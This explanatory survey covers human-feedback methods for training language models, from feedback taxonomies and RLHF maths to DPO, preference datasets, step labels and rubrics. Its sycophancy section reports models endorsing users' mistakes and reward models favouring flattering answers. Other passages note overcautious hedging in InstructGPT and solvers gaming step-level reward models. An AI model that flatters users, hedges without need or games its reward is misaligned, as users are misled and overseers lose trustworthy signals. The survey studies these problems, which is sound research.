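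The ten dimensions are not fully independent, so a researcher cannot always change one and hold the other nine fixed. Style is easy to change alone, since "Start at 1" and "Could I trouble you to start at 1?" differ in little else. Valence is harder to change alone. Truthful praise for the counting program has to be about the use of `range` or the conversion to a list, and truthful criticism has to be about the limits, so changing the valence also changes which part of the answer the comment covers.

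Borges and colleagues acknowledge one such connection, that goal and procedural feedback always cover at least part of the target, but their examples contain others. To illustrate granularity, they criticise a vague answer about the European election at three levels of detail. In the general comment they ask for the number of countries, while in the comments on sentences and words they also supply it, 27. In an experiment with these comments, finer feedback might work better only because it gives the number.

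The published version also replaces length with target coverage in the preprint's list of dimensions, although one of its appendices still gives the old list. Dropping length is defensible because other choices largely determine it, but experimenters still have to control for it.

Two people would also probably classify the same comment differently. If the comment is "The list should start at 1", one coder might call it learner status because it implies that the list starts somewhere else. Another might call it procedural because it tells the model what to change, and a third might call it peripheral because it clarifies the task. FELT's definition of peripheral feedback excludes instructions, yet the paper's example of a peripheral clarification is an instruction to read the question carefully and to admit not knowing the answer when that is the case. Many coders would call that procedural.

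Borges and colleagues report no test of agreement between coders, and the preprint concedes that new pieces of feedback may be hard to classify. The usual way to check is to have two people code the same comments separately and calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each label 60 percent of comments as learner status, 25 percent as procedural, 10 percent as peripheral and 5 percent as goal. They would agree on about 44 percent of comments by chance. If they actually agree on 80 percent, kappa is about 0.65, which is decent, but they still disagree on one comment in five. Such a test would take little work, and it should come before any claim that one content type works better than another.

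FELT is still useful as a checklist. A researcher who uses it this way will notice that a "detailed" comment also contains the answer, or that a "polite" comment is twice as long as the one it is compared with. For that purpose, the dimensions only need to draw attention to differences that might matter.

### Describing how feedback reaches the model

FELT is mainly about what a message contains. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* is more concerned with how people give feedback and how a system converts it into a reward. Its authors started with 18 papers on written feedback, added 22 on reinforcement learning, and eventually surveyed 141 papers from 2008 to 2024, including many on robots. They settled on nine dimensions, which would describe two reactions to the counting program roughly as follows:

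| Dimension | Options | User clicks thumbs-down | Reviewer corrects the code on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | Evaluate | Instruct |
| Expression | Explicit, implicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Engagement | Proactive, reactive | Proactive | Reactive |
| Target relation | Absolute, relative | Absolute | Relative to the first attempt |
| Content level | Instance, feature, meta-level | Instance | Instance |
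| Target actuality | Observed, hypothetical | Observed | Observed |
| Temporal granularity | From a single step to all behaviour | Whole answer | A few tokens |
| Choice set size | Binary, discrete, infinite | Binary | Practically infinite |
| Exclusivity | Only source of reward, or one of several | Depends on the system | Depends on the system |

FELT omits some of these distinctions, though they matter a good deal in practice. For example, when some users volunteer a thumbs-down, developers have to consider why others gave no feedback. Those users may have approved of the response or not cared. This problem doesn't arise with paid annotators who answer every question.

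The framework handles written feedback less well. It classes natural language as implicit feedback, along with gestures and facial expressions, because a system has to interpret it before producing a reward. The formal version represents every piece of feedback as a target and a value assigned to that target. One suggested way to get that value from a remark is a sentiment classifier, which outputs −1, 0 or +1. "That's wrong" and "The list starts at 0" might both become −1, which would lose the information that FELT was designed to describe. A better translation could keep more of that information, but the formalism doesn't specify how to build one.

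The framework's dimensions are meant to be exhaustive, relevant and orthogonal. Orthogonal here means that substantially different approaches should fall into separate dimensions, which is a weaker condition than independence. For instance, feedback without intent is always implicit, so the dimensions of intent and explicitness overlap by definition. Corrections are also hard to place, because the framework lists them as feedback on observed behaviour but elsewhere stresses that the person has to imagine a hypothetical better version.

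It also offers seven criteria for good feedback. Feedback should let people express what they mean (expressiveness) and take little effort to give (ease). It should be clear what the system measured and how uncertain the measurement is (definiteness), and the feedback should depend as little as possible on unrecorded circumstances (context independence). Feedback should also be consistent over repeated measurements (precision), be free of systematic error (unbiasedness), and reveal a lot about what people want (informativeness).

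These criteria conflict. A free-text critique of the counting program is expressive, but it takes longer than a click, and two reviewers will write different things. Choosing between two programs is quicker and probably more consistent, but less expressive. Raters also tend to give more positive than negative scores and to prefer longer or more expert-looking text, so feedback can be precise but biased. The framework makes these conflicts easier to see but gives no rule for resolving them, and the right balance plausibly differs between a coding assistant and a chatbot.

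### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, have a more unified proposal, developed with robots in mind. They interpret all feedback as a choice that a person makes, often without realising it, from a set of options. Someone who pushes a robot's arm aside has chosen that push over every other push and over doing nothing. The person tends to choose options with a high reward, so the choice is evidence about what the person values. The formula is

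P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E_{ξ∼ψ(c)}[r(ξ)]) / Σ_{c′∈C} exp(β · E_{ξ∼ψ(c′)}[r(ξ)])

Here C is the set of options and c is the one the person chose. The symbol ξ stands for an attempt, such as a program, and r(ξ) is its reward. The grounding function ψ specifies which attempts an option stands for, and E averages the reward over them. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best one. Training uses the formula to look for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

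When an annotator compares two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard tool for learning from preferences. Suppose the correct counting program has reward 1, the faulty one has reward 0, and β is 2. The annotator then picks the correct program with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88.

For a correction, the options are all the edits a reviewer might make. Suppose there are only three: leaving the program alone (reward 0), fixing only the start (reward 0.5), and fixing both the start and the end (reward 1). With β still at 2, the reviewer makes the full correction with probability e² / (e⁰ + e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.67. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, a 2025 experiment, simplifies this by treating a correction as a comparison between the new version and the old one, which brings the probability back to 0.88.

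Ratings are harder to fit into the framework. The 2025 experiment's formal appendix defines the options as numbers attached to one attempt, and the grounding function returns that attempt whichever number the rater picks, so all the options have the same expected reward. On a scale from 1 to 10, the choice formula gives every rating a probability of 0.1, however good or bad the program is, so ratings would provide no information about the program's quality. For ratings, the experiment drops the formula and trains the reward model to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the rating.

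Another repair is to reinterpret the options, so that a thumbs-up stands for the program as written and a thumbs-down for the program the rater expected. If the expected program has reward 0.5 and the actual one has reward 0, the probability of a thumbs-down is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73. This works, but the calculation then depends on a guess about what the rater expected.

This difficulty is greater with written critiques. A reviewer who writes "the list starts at 0" has in some sense chosen that sentence over all others, but someone still has to specify which programs it stands for. The formula unifies the kinds of feedback by leaving most of the difficult work to the grounding function.

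The set of options is another weak point. A LessWrong post, *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, describes what happens when the person considered different options from those the robot's designers assumed. For example, a reviewer might fix the limits of `range` and leave the function's name unchanged. A system built on the assumption that the reviewer considered every possible edit will treat the unchanged name as evidence that the name was ideal, even though the reviewer may not have thought about it.

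People who give feedback to a model also save effort, and the formula has no term for that. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asked for the proposal to address the cost of feedback, and thought this could help a system decide which kind to request. For the counting program, asking for a correction is sensible when a programmer is available, but a comparison may be better value when only a crowd of non-experts is.

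### An experiment with six kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* applied some of these ideas to ten control tasks. In six, a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker or a swimmer, learns to move. In another, a robot arm sweeps an object into place, and the remaining three involve driving in traffic. Each task has a known reward function, so the researchers could generate feedback by computer, train an agent on it, and then measure the agent's performance against the known function.

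For each task they collected about 10,000 segments of behaviour, each up to 50 steps long, and simulated six kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | How the researchers simulated it | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted each segment's total reward into ten equal ranges | To predict the number |
| Comparison | Preferred the segment with the higher reward, leaving out near-ties | To rank the preferred segment higher |
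| Demonstration | Recorded a well-trained agent | To rank it above random behaviour |
| Correction | Let the well-trained agent replay a segment from the same start, and kept the result if it was better | To rank it above the original |
| Description | Grouped similar situations and actions, and gave each group its average reward | To predict the number |
| Descriptive preference | Preferred the group with the higher average reward | To rank the preferred group higher |

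They trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained new agents on the rewards it predicted. In three tasks, agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the experts that had learned from the true reward. In others, including the swimmer and a four-legged "ant", the agents did much worse. Descriptions and descriptive preferences gave the best results overall, though demonstrations did best on the swimmer. In many tasks, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, which are the usual choice.

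The descriptions probably had an unfair advantage. Each description contained an average of true rewards for individual steps, while a rating reduced up to 50 steps to one of ten numbers. No person could accurately assign an average reward to each of thousands of groups of joint angles and movements. The researchers note that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

The researchers also added random errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on descriptions deteriorated least, while those trained on ratings and comparisons deteriorated more. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final agent, especially when the feedback consisted of corrections. The researchers suspect this happened because the errors mostly affected pairs of similar quality, so training relied more on the clear cases.

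Surprisingly, reward models whose predictions closely tracked the true reward did not reliably produce better agents. On the ant task, the predictions tracked the true reward well, but the agents were mediocre. On the humanoid task, the predictions tracked it less closely, yet some agents came close to the expert. At least in these tasks, checking a reward model against held-out judgements therefore cannot replace training an agent and testing it.

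Combining all six kinds of feedback had mixed results. Averaging the six reward models' predictions matched the best single kind on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the average single kind and sometimes did worse. In preliminary trials on the running task, combinations that left out corrections did better, so adding a kind of feedback can make the result worse.

The researchers leave language models to future work, and little of the ranking is likely to carry over to them. A "description" here is a number attached to a group of similar situations, so its success provides no evidence about written comments. Movements can be averaged meaningfully, but the average of two Python programs would not run. The reward models were also small networks trained from scratch, whereas a reward model for text usually starts from a language model that has already learned concepts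 such as loops in code. Most chatbot requests have no true reward that could be used to generate ratings or check the result.

The finding about comparisons applies somewhat more widely, because it shows that they have no general mathematical advantage in reward learning. But developers use comparisons largely because they expect people to find them easier than absolute scores, and a simulation without people cannot test that.

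## Comparing two answers: preference feedback in InstructGPT

In 2017 researchers used people's comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Others then used comparisons to train language models to summarise text. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, a set of models meant to handle almost anything its customers asked for. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which wrote fluently but often failed to follow instructions. When a user asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

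The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became the standard way to train chatbots, and most later work on feedback for language models builds on it or addresses its weaknesses.

### Demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote the answers. They also wrote some of the prompts, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Most of the other prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT on a test page.

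The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, and is much quicker than asking for each one separately. At first the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, and the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training examples closely but predicted new choices badly. Each answer appeared in up to eight comparisons, so the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. Processing all the comparisons from one ranking in a single training step solved the problem.

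Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They did this because they had postponed the design questions about when a model should refuse a request.

### From rankings to rewards

The reward model was a smaller version of GPT-3, with 6 billion weights, that read a request x and an answer y and returned a single number r(x, y). To connect these numbers with the contractors' choices, OpenAI used the Bradley-Terry model, which is also a special case of reward-rational choice:

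P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the correct counting program has a reward of 1.2 and the faulty one has 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, so a contractor should prefer the correct program about 69 percent of the time. With equal rewards, the probability would be 50 percent.

Training looks for rewards that make the actual choices probable. For each comparison it reduces

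loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. If the contractor picks the correct program, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap between the rewards a little. If the contractor picks the faulty one, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap by more.

Adding 5 to both rewards makes them 6.2 and 5.4 but leaves the difference at 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. Comparison data therefore can't show which pair of numbers is right, and two useless programs can differ by 0.8 as easily as two good ones. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure. OpenAI had to choose a zero point itself, and shifted the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

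A comparison also contains no advice, so the reward model has to learn from thousands of comparisons that people dislike code with this kind of error.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a comparison may not show how strong the preference is. The Bradley-Terry model estimates strength from how consistently people choose, which can be misleading. Suppose 99 out of 100 programmers prefer a tidy program to an identical one with a stray blank line, but only 90 out of 100 prefer the correct counting program to the faulty one, because the other ten don't notice the error. The model then gives a larger reward gap for the blank line (4.6) than for the error (2.2).

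### Training without drifting too far

In the last step, the model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. This step needed no new human labels.

A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared. If training pushes the policy far from those, it may find odd answers that score highly but that nobody would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model trained on demonstrations, here called π₀:

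objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

The policy in training is π, and β scales the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose π₀ writes the correct counting program one time in four and the faulty one otherwise. A policy that writes the correct one three times in four has a divergence of ¾ · log 3 + ¼ · log ⅓ ≈ 0.55, and a policy that always writes the correct one has a divergence of log 4 ≈ 1.39.

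The best policy under this objective multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 and β = 0.4, the policy writes the correct program 71 percent of the time. Halving β raises this to 95 percent. A smaller β lets training follow the reward model more closely, including where the reward model is wrong.

Training on the reward also made the model worse at some tasks, such as reading comprehension and translating from French. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this decline by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last step. Raising β worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and still did not restore all the lost performance.

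The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's. The reinforcement learning run used less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

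The contractors who supplied the training data also judged the results, but a second group, who had supplied none, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the model had not simply learned the first group's tastes, though both groups came from the same vendors.

The model learned some unhelpful habits from the contractors. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told the contractors to reward humility.

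### Doing without the reward model

RLHF requires developers to train a second model and then sample new answers throughout reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, known as DPO, that trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It takes the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a constant that depends only on x

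The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

The two methods match in the earlier example. The best policy for β = 0.4 raised the probability of the correct program from 25 to 71 percent and lowered that of the faulty one from 75 to 29 percent. Putting those numbers into the brackets gives 0.8, the original difference in rewards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the comparison with π₀ still contains the penalty for drifting.

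The original DPO paper reported results similar to or better than those of PPO, with hardly any tuning. However, DPO does not make the labels more informative. Its usual form also learns only from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning can also score new answers that the policy generates during training.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

People often know which of two answers they prefer without being able to say what a good answer would contain. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose plot, pace and creativity no program can check. A developer who cannot define "engaging" can still collect thousands of choices between stories and train a model on them. This seems to me the strongest argument for comparisons, and it has lasted better than the others.

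Annotators also don't need a rating scale to compare answers. It is difficult to decide whether a Shakespearean poem about roses deserves a 5 or a 6, and annotators use scales differently. A lenient annotator might rate every answer one point higher than a colleague does, but their comparisons would be the same. The cancellation that prevents the reward model from learning absolute quality also removes this kind of leniency.

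Comparisons sometimes cost more than ratings. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both from GPT-3.5, an inexpensive OpenAI model at the time, paying about $6 per thousand ratings and about $13 per thousand comparisons. The comparisons cost more because the researchers requested each one twice, with the answers in both orders, in case the model favoured whichever came first. Ranking several answers at once, as OpenAI's contractors did, lowers the cost per comparison.

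### How consistent the labels are

The second group of InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the first, even though only the first group had taken a screening test. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons, so carelessness is probably not the main cause of disagreement. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, and the reward model averaged out the disagreements.

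Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same preferences. Annotators rated answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared the same answers in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a 5 beat a 4 and two 5s tied. The two methods gave different results for 59.4 percent of the 500 pairs.

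Ratings and comparisons gave opposite winners in only 14.2 percent of the pairs. In the other conflicts, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Ordinary disagreement between people could explain most of this inconsistency. In a separate check on comparisons, agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others was 62.7 percent, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, is about 63 percent.

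Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then compared the chosen answers with those of a stronger OpenAI model. Alpaca alone won 33.9 percent of the time, against 39.2 percent with the ratings-trained reward model and 45.1 percent with the comparison-trained one. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model improved on Alpaca alone by 5 points and the comparison-trained one by 4.3, so comparisons no longer had an advantage. Developers who both train and test with comparisons may therefore overestimate their gains.

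### Confident answers and missed errors

Annotators can also agree on a wrong judgment. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked some crowdworkers to check 900 answers for ten kinds of error and others to give the answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

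They then told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, without showing the annotators these instructions. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves:

| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
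| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each of five styles, so the exact rates are uncertain, and they knew what they were testing. Even so, the crowdworkers found errors in assertive answers at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, and sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

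Assertiveness and overall quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68). Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. They rightly call this finding preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways. The overall scores were ratings, not comparisons, but annotators who miss an error when rating an answer will presumably also miss it when comparing two.

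### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for instance by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and then used a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features. The statistical model was right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

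Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer won, but no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, as did many other qualities more desirable than agreement.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but the sycophantic answer still won 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts with the help of a similar reward model, so these results apply to unusually persuasive sycophantic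 answers. The 95 percent figure may also partly reflect a reasonable preference for answers with more explanation.

Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes came from being persuaded. A user who already believes the false claim might well be easier to persuade.

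Using such a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise arguments that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But the model was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, and using the same reward model to choose the best of several answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that the researchers measured.

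Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the question with three datasets and separated justified agreement from unjustified agreement. A model judge assessed whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The gap below is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

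| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. That conclusion fits HH-RLHF but not Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers to their own questions. The largest gap they report for Chatbot Arena is for invalid claims about morals and relationships, where people may most want to hear that they are right. Votes from users with a stake in the answer can therefore reward flattery strongly, although human comparisons do not inevitably reward it. User reactions also played a part in the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

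### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

When a program can check a model's answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, developers now often train the model on the result. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that human preferences are still needed for other tasks. Their dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, including people with science degrees, programmers and fluent speakers of 13 languages other than English.

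Three to five annotators judged each pair. They could call an answer slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could also declare both answers invalid, which is a judgement of absolute quality, but the researchers removed every pair that received this label.

Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. Much of this agreement comes from how the data was cleaned. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most closely and discarded the pair if even those were too far apart. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often annotators agreed before cleaning. Discarding disputed pairs may also remove cases in which people want different things.

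Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, a test of telling correct answers from subtly wrong ones, where the previous best was 70.1 percent. They were still less accurate when the wrong answer was longer. The model trained on the English data chose a short correct answer over a short wrong one 84.6 percent of the time, but over a longer wrong one only 59.8 percent. The accuracy of the model trained on the multilingual data fell less, from 84.7 to 78.3 percent.

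Training with the English reward model raised Llama 3.3, an open Meta model, from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark scored by a model judge. Surprisingly, training with the multilingual reward model raised it only to 69.8. The English data may have suited the benchmark better. The judge and the English reward model may also both have scored longer answers higher, in which case part of the gain came only from style.

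Developers have since changed how they use the comparisons. Generative reward models write out an assessment before giving a score, and in Wang and colleagues' tests they were more accurate than models that only give a score. In May 2025 the researchers considered them much less practical for RLHF, because each judgement took more than 100 times as much computation. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that by December NVIDIA was using one for RLHF, trained on HelpSteer3, votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later model that reused this data. The reward model compared every pair of attempts at a prompt, and an adjustment discouraged needless length.

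Other developers collect no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes an existing public reward model, adds a penalty for length, and uses only the prompts from HH-RLHF. Human choices still influence a model trained this way, but indirectly, and the people who made those choices were judging answers from older, weaker models.

*Thomson* (2026) also used DPO outside chat, to prepare a model for research tasks that take many steps. It found decision points in completed runs and paired a better and a worse continuation from the same point, such as searching for a source and answering without one. This makes the comparison more informative, because the two options share everything up to the decision and the label applies to a single step.

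*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two newer datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people from varied backgrounds judge answers to their own prompts. In PRISM, participants score every answer from 1 to 100, which shows how strongly they prefer one answer to another, while participants in Community Alignment pick the best of four. In both, participants sometimes add a written comment explaining their judgment, which a comparison alone doesn't record.

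## Scoring parts and criteria separately: fine-grained labels and rubrics

A preference between two long answers doesn't show which sentences decided it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to mark the errors in an answer. OpenAI did something similar for the steps of mathematical solutions. Since 2025, the idea has mostly taken the form of rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria for judging an answer.

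### Marking errors in long answers

Wu and colleagues had T5-large, a small model, answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were false or that the passages didn't support. They also noted what information was missing from the answer. Annotators seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained an error. The researchers therefore labelled facts by the sentence, relevance by the part of a sentence between commas or semicolons, and completeness by the whole answer.

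Each type of error has its own reward model. The relevance and fact models return +1 for a piece of text without an error and −1 otherwise, while the completeness model scores the whole answer. Training multiplies these rewards by weights (0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness) and gives each one at the end of the text it scores.

In the paper's example, someone asks whether water boils faster at high altitude. The model replies that it takes longer, which is false, and then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, plus 0.3 for completeness. A single overall reward of −0.35 would not show that only the first sentence was wrong.

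An experiment on toxic language shows that the position of rewards in a text matters, not only their total. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued prompts that often provoke offensive text. One version received a single reward at the end, based on the toxicity of the whole text. The other received one after each sentence, for any fall in toxicity since the previous sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, because the intermediate scores cancel. Yet the single reward lowered toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, while the sentence rewards lowered it to 0.081.

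For the factual questions, the researchers compared their method with RLHF on overall preferences from the same annotators:

| Training | Text without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Plus overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Plus separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These scores came from the same reward models used in training, which favours the model trained with separate rewards, but human annotators found the same pattern. When annotators judged overall quality on 200 questions, they preferred the model with separate rewards on 30.5 percent and the preference-trained one on 24.5 percent, a difference of 12 answers that could easily be chance. The evidence that separate rewards reduce particular kinds of error is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve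 answers overall.

The detailed labels took about as long to collect as preferences, roughly six minutes per question, because comparing four long answers is also slow. Developers can also adjust the weight of each reward. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 made answers about a quarter shorter, but the share of sentences without factual errors fell from 81.6 to 76.0 percent. Removing the relevance reward made answers about three-quarters longer, because the model copied large parts of the passages, which scored well on completeness. Later, models trained on rubrics behaved in much the same way.

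### Labelling each step of a solution

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) applied the idea to mathematics. Outcome supervision trains a reward model only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on a label for each step. OpenAI's labellers read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

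The researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had the wrong final answer, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Four steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.81, and if one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.09. Longer solutions tend to score lower even when every step looks sound. For example, twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67.

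The reward model trained on step labels was used to pick the best of many solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 78.2 percent of its picks were correct. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the model trained on outcomes. The two models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels still gave clearly better results. An earlier study of grade-school problems had found little difference, perhaps because the problems were easier and it had used far fewer labels.

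Lightman and colleagues used the step scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver. Training is a harder test because the solver can learn to write steps that the reward model wrongly scores as good. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) describes step reward models as problematic when used as the main reward. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also cites evidence that these models usually fail on problems harder than those in the standard datasets.

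Human step labels became much less important in practice once developers could train on automatic checks of the final answer, which are cheaper and much harder to game. However, these checks still give full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Researchers have since looked for ways to judge steps with fewer resources. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes reward models trained on automatically generated labels or with formal verification tools, and proposes replacing learned judgements with programmed checks where possible. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a solution's outcome is right. The model also becomes better at checking individual steps, because finding the faulty step helps it judge the outcome correctly.

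### Who writes a rubric and how a model applies it

Medical advice usually has no final answer that a program can check. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, uses about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, and a model judge decides which ones each answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method from testing models to training them.

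Expert criteria are expensive, so they had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The models saw a reference answer to each question and wrote about seven or eight criteria on average. They labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, GPT-4o-mini read each attempt and decided whether it met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

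score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights.

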